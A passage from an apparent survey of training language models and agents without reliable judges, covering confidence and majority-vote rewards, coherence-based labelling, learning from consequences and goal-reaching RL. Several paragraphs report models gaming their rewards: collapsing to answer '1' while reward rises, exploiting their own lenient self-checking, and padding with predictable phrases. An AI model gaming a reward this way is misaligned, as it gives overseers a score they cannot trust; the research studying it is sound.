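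A good average score can still include severe failures. A score of 0.01 could mean that the model misses every requirement by 0.1, or that it meets 99% of them and fails the rest completely. The proof also assumes that the developer stops changing the model before drawing the new requirements. Choosing between models on the same test, or retraining after each failure, would gradually turn the test into another optimization target.

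The automated-researcher study offers some practical support for the idea, because optimising several benchmarks of one failure generalised to an unseen benchmark, while optimising only one did not. But people already knew what deception or flattery looked like and could write tests for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that how to choose requirements that faithfully represent human intentions is still an open problem. Each requirement also needs a loss that someone can calculate. A proof checker provides one for mathematics, but someone would again have to judge the result of a research plan or a change to an ecosystem.

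## Rewards computed from the model's own confidence and consistency

When no judge is reliable, a developer can score a model's answers using the model's own signals. Two common ones are its confidence while writing an answer and how often it gives the same answer on repeated attempts. These *intrinsic rewards* don't require known correct answers, human ratings or outside checks. Training on them often raises accuracy at first, because language models tend to be right more often when they are confident. But when a model is confident in a wrong answer, the training reinforces that answer.

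### Confidence and agreement

Confidence rewards use the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token $v$. The entropy of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty at step $t$, and a common reward is the negative of the average entropy over the answer:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t.$$

If only two tokens are possible, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33, so the more confident step gets a higher reward. A related reward, self-certainty, measures how far the token probabilities are from being equal.

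Agreement rewards compare several attempts at the same question. The usual version treats the most common final answer $\hat a$ as if it were correct:

$$r(x,y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if attempt } i \text{ ends in } \hat a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If eight attempts at a problem give 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once, the five attempts that gave 12 earn the reward. This works for numerical and multiple-choice answers but is harder to apply to essays, since no two are the same.

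### Why both amplify the model's first choice

The formula for the optimal policy shows what an agreement reward does. If the most common answer has probability $p$, one full update changes that to

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, a popular answer that starts at 60% rises to 80% after one full update and 92% after two. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so this happens whether the popular answer is right or wrong.

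Confidence rewards have a similar effect. If the reward is the log-probability the base model assigns to the whole answer, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$, which is equivalent to sampling the base model at a low temperature. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities of two answers change from 60% and 40% to 69% and 31%.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) turned the argument about majority votes into a theorem. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards.) They showed that the probability of the most common answer approaches 100% if that answer stays the most common throughout training and every update makes some minimum amount of progress towards the optimum.

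Each complete update multiplies the odds of the popular answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so after $k$ updates the odds are $e^{k/\beta}$ times their original value, which grows without limit. In the example, the combined probability of all other answers falls from 40% to 20%, then 8%, then 3%. Partial updates lead to the same result more slowly.

To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 attempts per step. At the start, the most common answer to each problem made up between 7% and 15% of the attempts. After 50 steps, it made up at least 98.5%, and no problem's most common answer had changed at any point during training.

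The theorem also assumes that each update uses the current model as its reference. If the KL penalty stayed tied to the original base model, the optimal policy in the example would stop at 80%. This would limit both the damage from a wrong answer and the benefit from a right one.

The assumption that the leading answer never changes holds only with enough attempts per question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by a small sample from errors the model makes most of the time. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote of nine attempts is wrong 27% of the time, and a vote of 65 only about 5%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the nine-attempt vote is wrong 73% of the time and the 65-attempt vote about 95%. Extra attempts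 therefore help only when the model already favours the right answer, and the votes alone don't show whether it does.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards by training the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers in three mathematics competitions. Later, the votes became more unanimous while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the size of each update batch, the KL penalty and the number of attempts, but nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

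The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly under majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At 90% per token, the total is 35% for ten tokens and about 0.003% for a hundred. The entropy rewards average over tokens, so the model could raise its score by repeating predictable phrases. The 2026 paper *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* warns of a similar problem in creative writing, where confidence rewards push models towards formulaic text.

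*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes and reports an extreme case of collapse. By the end of training, the model answered "1" to almost every question. Its average training reward had risen from 1.35 to 2.00, while its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. To prevent this, the paper stops the reward from acting directly on the tokens of the final answer, so that it only changes the reasoning before them. Accuracy then stayed close to that of a model trained on correct answers.

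A developer might not foresee such a collapse, even with a sample of correct answers to check against. Suppose 10% of attempts give the right answer, 30% give the same wrong answer, and the other 60% give various wrong answers. The vote picks the most common wrong answer, but it still scores 60% of the attempts correctly, because it gives zero to the various other wrong answers. *TRUER* (2026) calls this the "lucky hit" effect. As training makes the most common wrong answer more frequent, the other wrong answers become rarer and the accuracy of the reward falls towards zero.

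### Why training on wrong answers can still help

Majority-vote training can turn wrong majority answers into right ones. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an earlier experiment in which it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. If training only strengthened each problem's leading answer, it could not have corrected any wrong majorities, so something learned on one problem must have helped with others.

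Their explanation is that each training step sums the gradients from many problems and applies the total to one network. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The harm from wrong votes therefore depends on whether the errors from different problems point the same way. A hundred equal-sized gradients in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times the size of one, compared with a hundred times if they all point the same way. Unrelated wrong votes therefore largely cancel, while the shared signal from the correct votes remains.

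Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models with up to eight billion parameters. After they corrected for sampling noise, updates based on majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates based on correct answers. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. Reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random preserved the update's direction, but reversing the same share by a single rule based on answer length did not.

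This is consistent with the collapse to "1", an error that every problem can share. It is also a problem for superhuman tasks, where the most likely errors include misconceptions shared by a whole field, which would not cancel out. Even on ordinary mathematics, the equivalence holds only for individual updates, and a model trained on correct answers throughout still performed better by the end of training.

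He and colleagues also saw learning transfer between problems. They trained a model separately on each of six problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. This is a favourable example, because they chose those two from problems where self-training had already corrected the model's answer. Among the 25 problems in the original group, training on the problem itself corrected the model's answer in only two cases and made it wrong in one.

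### Small datasets and the collapse step

Dataset size strongly affected whether training collapsed. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on each of a set of random subsets, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Even when they picked 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong, the model's scores on two mathematics competitions improved.

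They suggest that a small dataset lets the model memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, the model trained on 32 problems had about half the KL divergence from the original model as the one trained on 512. These runs revisited 32 problems 600 times without collapsing, which is somewhat at odds with Wilson's prediction that revisiting the same problems causes trouble once their errors accumulate.

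Small datasets suit test-time training, which adapts a model to the questions it has to answer. A model trained with majority votes on 40 competition problems improved on those problems and on a different competition, and it didn't collapse. This could help with a small set of unsolved problems, provided the model already leans towards the right answers or learns something from the easier ones.

He and colleagues also use the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary RL with correct answers. They define the *model collapse step* as the point in majority-vote training at which the reward's accuracy drops below 1%. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary RL, so a short majority-vote run could help a developer choose which model to train. Finding the collapse steps took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven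 models with ordinary RL, and the collapse step predicted the gains better than pass@k did.

With the faster settings used for that estimate, three models collapsed within 22 steps and four lasted between 112 and 195 steps. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect a difference between two groups. The paper lists the measure as needing no correct answers, but a developer needs them to calculate the reward's accuracy as the paper defines it. On a superhuman task, the developer would have to use some other sign of collapse.

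### Checking one's own work

A model's verdict on its own answer may carry more information than its confidence, because answers are often easier to check than to produce. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 10 can make 34 as $4\times6+10$. Finding this expression takes some search, but checking it takes only arithmetic.

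Two small models solved puzzles and then judged their own solutions, with a positive verdict as the reward. Both ended up more accurate than with an entropy reward. After about 200 steps, the reward became less accurate as the model started to exploit its own lenient judging, but the reward's accuracy then recovered to above 50%, and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned with only one of the two checking prompts tested.

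He and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that rewards based on easy checking can avoid the limits of intrinsic rewards. They classify self-verification as external because the rules of arithmetic decide what is correct. But a model does the checking, and it can make mistakes that a calculator would not. Countdown is also about as easy to check as a task can be. If a model had to check a research plan instead, its verdict might depend on the same beliefs that produced the plan. *TRUER* similarly warns that a checker trained on majority answers can inherit the majority's mistakes.

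### Using the next passage as the answer

Ordinary text can also supply rewards, because what an author wrote next is a kind of answer. A simple method works like this:

1. Cut a document at some point and show the model everything before the cut.
2. Let the model reason about what comes next.
3. Have it predict the next token or passage.
4. Reward it for matching the real text, and repeat with other documents.

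He and colleagues review several versions. Reinforcement Pre-Training, or RPT, rewards correct predictions of the next token, and RLPT does the same for longer segments. A third method, RLP, rewards the reasoning for how much it improves the prediction. If $c$ is the text so far, $z$ the model's reasoning and $w$ the word that really comes next, the idea in its simplest form is

$$r=\log\pi(w\mid c,z)-\log\pi(w\mid c).$$

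Reasoning that raises the probability of the right word from 20% to 40% receives a reward of 0.69, and reasoning that leaves it unchanged receives zero. Another method, DuPO, checks whether a model can recover the original input from its own output, as in translating a sentence and then translating it back. Used alone, this check would also reward leaving the sentence untranslated.

The model cannot change what the author wrote, so these rewards don't drift with its beliefs as majority votes do. There is also far more text than anyone could label. He and colleagues therefore expect such methods, which they did not test, to scale better than intrinsic rewards.

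These rewards share a weakness of imitation on superhuman tasks, because people wrote the text that the model is rewarded for predicting. The model gets the reward for predicting a common mistake in the text, and nothing for a correct idea that the author missed. It may still learn to reason better by predicting the text, and could then apply that skill to new problems.

### Labels that support one another

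*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a way to train models on tasks that people can't label reliably. ICM uses the model to label statements as true or false, trying to find labels that are consistent across a whole set of questions. It then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

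A good set of labels should meet two conditions. Each label should be easy for the model to predict from all the others, and no two labels should contradict each other. For a dataset $D$ of questions $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D),$$

where $D\setminus(x_i,y_i)$ is every labelled example except the one in question, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

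Given that honesty is more harmless than lying, the model assigns a high probability to the claim that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and vice versa. Labelling both claims true therefore scores well. Labelling one true and the other false scores badly because no single idea of harmlessness would explain both labels. Without the rule against contradictions, the search could also score well by labelling every claim true, including the reversed versions, because each label would then be trivially easy to predict.

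There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the best.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If it is lower by an amount $\Delta$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
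5. Lower the temperature $T$ gradually and go back to step 2.

Accepting some worse sets early helps the search escape a bad start. The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 1 with a probability of 90% when $T=10$ and 37% when $T=1$.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and on which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). A fourth task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers chose it because models are much better at it than people, who were right only 60% of the time. These are the accuracies of Llama models after fine-tuning on labels from three sources:

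| Task | Dataset's labels | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K verification | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Before training, the Llama models scored between 48% and 60% on the first three tasks. Each Alpaca training label came from one person, while each test label came from a vote of four, so ICM did better than training on individual human judgements. Random labels with the same accuracy as ICM's worked less well, which suggests that the coherence of the labels helps apart from their accuracy.

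The researchers then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a version of ICM suited to long texts to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels and ran RL against it. They trained a second assistant the same way, using Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored about equally on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, produced the scores, so they measure agreement with that model rather than how satisfied people would be.

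ICM still needs people to choose the examples, define what counts as a contradiction and write the task description. For the assistant, the task was to judge which output was more helpful, harmless and honest. In the summary *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the same team adds that this human input gives only limited control over how the trained model behaves.

### Concepts that coherence cannot find

ICM fails when people want a concept that the model would not naturally use for the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems. They imagined a user who always prefers poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing about a poem's quality suggests that preference.

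Other researchers questioned how much ICM's search adds. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed Llama models a few examples with random labels before each question. This alone recovered 53% to 93% of the improvement from correctly labeled examples, probably because it made the task and answer format clear. A simple method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions recovered at least 83%.

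They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and someone without correct answers would not have known when to stop. They found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test too. Its rule against contradictions grouped answers by whether they were actually true or false, so recognising one false answer could reveal the labels of several others. The correct labels therefore contributed to the 90.9% score.

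Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested the simpler method of reusing predictions, along with several methods that look for truth in a network's internal activity, but did not run ICM because it takes a lot of compute. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements mainly by political leaning.

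The methods also did poorly at spotting malicious computer commands when almost all of their training examples were safe, as they would be for a developer looking for rare sabotage. They were about as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics. Combining several methods, or adding some easy questions with known answers, only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

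### Eliciting knowledge and creating it

Training without labels can greatly raise a model's accuracy, but most of the gain has to come from information the model already had. A Llama model that starts near 50% on GSM8K verification and reaches 77% using its own labels must already have contained most of what it needed to recognise a correct solution. Weak-to-strong generalization also relies on what the model already knows, but ICM doesn't have even weak human labels to show which concept people want.

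Correct labels can teach a model something new. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct labels gained around ten percentage points. The label-free methods they tested gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM itself at that size. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a limit on label-free methods, because its guarantee depends on how closely the pre-trained model matches the process that produced the data.

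Eliciting knowledge is not entirely distinct from creating it, because a model that checks its answers against each other may combine facts it has already learned into a new conclusion. This might produce many new results in mathematics, where conclusions follow from premises. But checking for consistency cannot establish whether a new alloy cracks in the cold unless the answer follows from what the model has already learned.

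Even when a model represents the correct answers, optimizing for coherence may select different ones. A model trained on human writing can represent both what is true and what people believe, and both form coherent sets of labels. Researchers can tell the two apart on TruthfulQA because people have already found and corrected the misconceptions it tests. If everyone shares a mistake about a superhuman task, a model that reproduces it would look just as coherent as one that answers correctly, and nobody would have the correct labels needed to detect the mistake.

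## Learning from the consequences of actions without a score

An agent can learn from what happens after it acts, even if nobody can judge the action. For example, a website might return an error message, a program might crash, or a block might slide off a table. These outcomes come from the environment, so they can contradict a mistaken belief, which a vote among the model's own answers cannot do. But they don't show which outcomes people want, so every method that learns from them has to get that information from another source.

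### Trying alternatives to the expert's action

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues get it from demonstrations. Their method adds the learner's own experience to a set of expert records:

1. Take a state from a demonstration, along with the action the expert took there.
2. Let the model propose several other actions.
3. Carry out each of them from that state and record the state that follows.
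4. Train the model on these records, either by having it predict what happened or by having it explain why the expert's action was better.

Suppose an expert booking a flight enters 14 March as the departure date. The model instead enters 30 February, and the site shows an error because that date does not exist. The training data for a model that only imitates the expert would not include this error message, because the expert never made the mistake.

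In the prediction version, which the researchers call implicit world modelling, the model reads the page and the action and learns to predict the next page. If $a_i^j$ is the $j$-th alternative in expert state $s_i$, and $s_i^j$ is the state it led to, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta\big(s_i^{j}\mid s_i,a_i^{j}\big).$$

The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the error message after reading "30 February". The same network later chooses the actions, so it can use what it has learned about the site. The examples also include the results of the expert's actions. After one pass through them, the model trains on the demonstrations by ordinary imitation.

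In the explanation version, called self-reflection, the model sees both actions and both results, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's choice was better. For the flight, it might write that 30 February is not a real date, so the search cannot continue, while 14 March brings up a list of flights. The model then trains to produce the explanation and the expert's action $a_i$ from the page alone:

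$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refl}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i,j}\log p_\theta\big(c_i^{j},a_i\mid s_i\big).$$

This time it does not see the error message, so it has to learn to notice the problem before entering the date.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on three models, ranging from three to eight billion parameters. The table gives the results for the largest, Llama-3.1-8B. The SearchQA figures measure how closely the answers match the correct ones, and the other figures are the share of tasks completed.

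| Environment | Task | Imitation | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores described in text | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld | Experiments in a simulated laboratory | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips of several days | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| BFCLv3 | Using software tools over several turns | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tau-Bench | Customer service for a shop | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
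| SearchQA | Questions that need several searches | 41.0% | 44.3% | 41.8% |
| WebShop | Finding and buying a product | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | Tasks on realistic websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both versions beat imitation for every model in every environment, by 0.6 to 18.4 percentage points, with no extra training steps. Prediction helped most in environments that behaved consistently, such as WebShop, while explanation helped most where the agent had to plan around constraints, such as a travel budget. Some of the gains were measured on few tasks. WebArena-Lite has only 165, so the rise from 4.9% to 8.5% means the agent completed 14 tasks instead of eight.

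The extra experience also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation learning with all of them, and in ALFWorld half was enough. On ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, prediction raised the 8B model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%, a larger gain than on familiar tasks.

Seeing the outcomes seems to matter. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on those explanations lowered WebShop success from 47.3% to 25.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to invented facts in the explanations. They also tried direct preference optimisation, with the expert's action as the preferred answer and the alternatives as rejected ones. It reached 53.1%, but training collapsed within tens of steps.

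Early experience also made later RL more effective. In WebShop, the original Llama-3.1-8B never succeeded, and GRPO raised its success rate to only 0.8%. The same RL procedure reached 80.5% when it started from the imitation model and 91.4% when it started from the prediction model. After RL, models with early experience finished ahead of imitation models in all three environments tested.

### What the expert still supplies

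The agent can learn from the error message that 30 February doesn't work, but it has to learn where the traveller wants to go from the task description and the demonstrations. Every alternative action starts from a state that an expert reached, and the agent records only the next state. It therefore won't learn that a passenger name is wrong if the mistake causes no trouble until the airport. The method covers some of the mistakes that lead to compounding errors, mostly those with immediate results.

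The explanation version also depends on the expert being right, because it prompts the model to justify the expert's action rather than decide which action was better. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations worked best with about two to four alternatives, partly because larger sets sometimes included other successful actions. On a superhuman task, an alternative could be better than anything the expert would do, and training would then teach the model a false reason for avoiding it.

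Some of the demonstrations were selected using rewards or known answers. For Tau-Bench, the researchers had a language model attempt each task four times and kept only the attempts that earned the full reward. For SearchQA, they kept attempts whose final answers matched the known ones. Creating this data therefore required a way to recognise success, although the later training used no reward.

The agent must also be able to return to the same state and try a different action. This is easy in a simulated shop, but on a live booking site one of those actions might buy a ticket, which may be hard to reverse.

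### Training on written comments

One consequence of an action can be feedback on the work. For example, a user may write that a program is correct but slow, or a test suite may show which input made it crash. RL usually reduces this feedback to one number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that a needlessly repetitive answer and a concise answer full of typos might both score 0.8, although they need different corrections.

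Their *feedback-conditional policy* keeps the words. It learns which answers tend to receive which comments, so a user can later ask for an answer of the kind that would receive a particular comment. If $p(c\mid x,y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ receives comment $c$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,y).$$

Suppose 5% of a base model's programs are correct and fast, 45% are correct but slow, and 50% are wrong. A reviewer gives the comment "correct and fast" to 80% of the correct and fast programs, 10% of the correct but slow ones, and 2% of the wrong ones. Multiplying each kind's share by the rate at which it gets this comment, then rescaling to 100%, gives 42% correct and fast, 47% correct but slow, and 11% wrong. Asking the model for a program that would get this comment therefore makes a correct and fast program about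 eight times as likely, but nearly half the programs would still be slow because the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes.

Training has two stages:

1. The base model answers a set of prompts, and a person or another model comments on each answer.
2. The model trains to reproduce each answer when it sees the comment placed before the prompt. This includes answers with bad or mixed comments.
3. In the second stage, the model answers new prompts with a favourable comment placed in front of them.
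4. It receives fresh comments on these answers, trains on the answers with the comments they really received, and repeats the process.

If the model prompts itself for a fast program and writes a slow one, it learns what a slow program looks like. It learns from every attempt, and nobody has to sort the good answers from the bad.

In pilot experiments, Luo and colleagues found that this method matched or outperformed both GRPO and fine-tuning on selected good answers, without using a verifier or converting comments to numbers. They describe their implementation as naive and expect that better training techniques could improve it.

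The method is closer to reward maximisation than it looks. Luo and colleagues prove that the ideal policy also maximises a reward of $\log p(c^{+}\mid x,y)$, where $c^{+}$ is the favourable comment, with the usual KL penalty and $\beta=1$. But nobody has to choose a numerical reward, and a comment can carry more than one kind of information.

Rare success remains a problem because, if the base model never writes a correct proof, the data contain no proof with the comment "correct". Luo and colleagues hope that a model can combine parts of mixed comments, as an image generator can combine familiar ideas to draw a banana surfing on the ocean. This seems plausible for a program that must be both correct and short, if the model has seen programs with each quality. It is less clear why comments on failed proofs would teach a model to write a valid one.

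The comments can also be wrong. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, warn that models trained this way may learn to follow mistaken criticism, and that the approach has no formal guarantees. A program's error report is usually accurate, though the model may misread the cause of the error. A person's comment on a superhuman result is limited by how well that person understands the result.

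### Learning which actions lead where

Goal-reaching methods need neither experts nor comments. The user shows the agent a state to reach, such as a picture of a block in a bin, and the agent works out how to get there from records of its own attempts. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed that learning to sort pairs of examples is enough to estimate which actions lead to a goal:

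1. Let the agent act, and store every attempt.
2. Pick a state $s$ and action $a$ from one attempt, and pair them with a state $g^{+}$ that the same attempt reached later.
3. Pair the same $s$ and $a$ with a later state $g^{-}$ from another attempt picked at random.
4. Train a network, the critic, to tell which pairs belong together.
5. Train the policy to pick actions to which the critic gives a high score for the goal it has been asked to reach, then collect more attempts.

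The critic turns the state and action into one list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and the goal into another, $\psi(g)$. Its score $f(s,a,g)$ is the product $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)$. One common objective is

$$\max_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(f(s,a,g^{+})\big)+\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(f(s,a,g^{-})\big)\Big)\Big].$$

True and random pairs are equally common in training. If $p(g\mid s,a)$ is how often $g$ follows this action, and $p(g)$ is how often it turns up overall, the ideal critic judges a pair to be true with probability $p(g\mid s,a)/[p(g\mid s,a)+p(g)]$. Setting this equal to $\sigma(f)$ gives

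$$f^{*}(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

Suppose a doorway makes up 3% of all the later states in the records, but 12% of those that follow a left turn and 1% of those that follow a right turn. The left turn scores $\log 4$ and the right turn scores $\log\frac13$, so an agent whose goal is the doorway turns left. The overall frequency $p(g)$ is the same for both actions, so it does not affect the choice.

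Training picks the later state a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. For $\gamma=0.99$, the average is 100 steps. Sampling this way makes the critic measure the discounted probability of being at the goal in future. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this probability equals the expected total reward when the reward at each step is proportional to the chance of reaching the goal on the next one. The agent never receives or calculates this reward. Newer methods, such as the one in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026), rely on the same result.

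A failed attempt is still useful because it shows one way to reach the outcome it produced. A robot that tries to lift a block but knocks it to the left has learned one way to move a block left. GRPO would learn nothing from a group of such failures.

The critic's ratings depend on how the agent has behaved so far. If the agent usually trips after going through the left door, the critic may give that door a low rating, even though it lies on the shortest route. New attempts can correct the rating if the agent still goes through the door sometimes.

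### Reaching a goal for the first time

It is hard for an agent to learn to reach a goal it has never reached, because its records contain no example of success. Earlier work therefore gave the agent easier intermediate goals. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead gave the agent only the hard goal in every attempt. They expected this to work badly, because the critic's scores for an unvisited goal should be meaningless and nothing in the method explicitly encourages exploration.

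The experiments used three tasks for a simulated robot arm and one spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task and 400,000 at the maze. The table shows how soon the goal-reaching agent first succeeded, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 |
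| Navigating the spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Inserting a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

Long before it succeeded, the agent learned to move the arm, then to push the object, and finally to pick it up. It outperformed the same method trained on a range of human-designed goals, from easy to hard. It also outperformed a standard RL algorithm with a dense reward, which rarely reached the goals. In separate runs, the agent found different solutions to the block task. In one run it pushed the block against a wall and flicked it into the other bin, while in another it picked the block up and dropped it in gently.

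Liu and colleagues could not fully explain why this works. The agent tries to reach one goal, but it also trains on states it reached by accident, and it performed worse without them. Replacing the two-part critic with a single network made exploration ineffective. This suggests that the way the critic represents states guides the agent towards useful behaviour before it has seen the goal.

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work that partly explains this. As the critic learns how the environment behaves, it can rule out routes that have failed, so the agent then tries others.

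Learning without a score does not guarantee good exploration. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head towards the goal, got stuck and left many places unexplored. For a superhuman task, nobody may know in advance whether the goal is possible.

Nimonkar and colleagues extended the method to teams in battles based on the video game StarCraft II. Each unit chose its own actions, but all shared the goal of reducing the enemies' total health to zero. In four of five settings, only this method won any battles. In the fifth, it won about three times as often as the best alternative. The competing methods in this comparison received a reward only for winning, so they had almost nothing to learn from. In one setting, the goal-reaching team first tried to run away, then learned to stand still and shoot approaching enemies, all before it had won a battle.

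### Deeper networks and longer tasks

RL networks for tasks like these usually have two to five layers, far fewer than language models. One reason is that a large network can learn little from rare rewards. Contrastive training gives the network many more examples, because almost any two moments from the stored attempts can form a pair.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes larger networks worthwhile. Networks of up to 64 layers performed two to five times better than four-layer versions of the same algorithm on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times better in some long mazes, and more than 50 times better on some simulated humanoid tasks. On one humanoid maze, performance kept improving as the researchers deepened the critic to 1,024 layers.

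The largest ratios come from very weak starting points. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal, so a fifty-fold improvement is possible only if the four-layer network spent at most 20 steps there. But deeper networks also produced different behaviour. The four-layer humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target. With 16 layers it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in a maze. Improvements often came suddenly at a particular depth.

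Wang and colleagues also examined why depth helped. In a maze where the agent must first move away from its goal, the four-layer critic gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even if a wall stood in between. The 64-layer critic learned the route around the wall. Depth also helped agents combine short journeys into longer ones. After training only on goals up to three units away, the deepest network sometimes reached a goal about six units away.

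A deep network could not make up for poor exploration. When a shallow network collected all the data, deep and shallow learners performed about equally badly. The researchers also found little evidence that depth helped when the agent trained on a fixed dataset. The gains from depth depend on the deep network trying things itself and learning from the results.

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the contrastive critic with one that estimates when the agent will arrive. For each future step $t$, it predicts $h(t)$, the chance of reaching the goal at that step if the agent has not reached it before. The chance that the arrival time $T_g$ is later than $t$ is

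$$\Pr(T_g>t)=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big).$$

If the chance of arriving is 10% at every step, the agent has a 35% chance of still being on its way after ten steps. The policy picks actions that make late arrival less likely. Medical researchers use the same mathematics to study how long patients survive, including patients still alive when a study ends. Similarly, an attempt that ends before reaching the goal still shows that the journey takes longer than the attempt lasted.

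With networks half as deep, the new method clearly outperformed the contrastive one in seven of 12 environments, by two to eight times on long tasks that require stable movement. When a maze was made four times as large, the contrastive method's success rate fell below 30%, while the new method's stayed above 80%. The new method did badly on one difficult pushing task because the arm rarely touched the cube during exploration, which left few useful outcomes to learn from.

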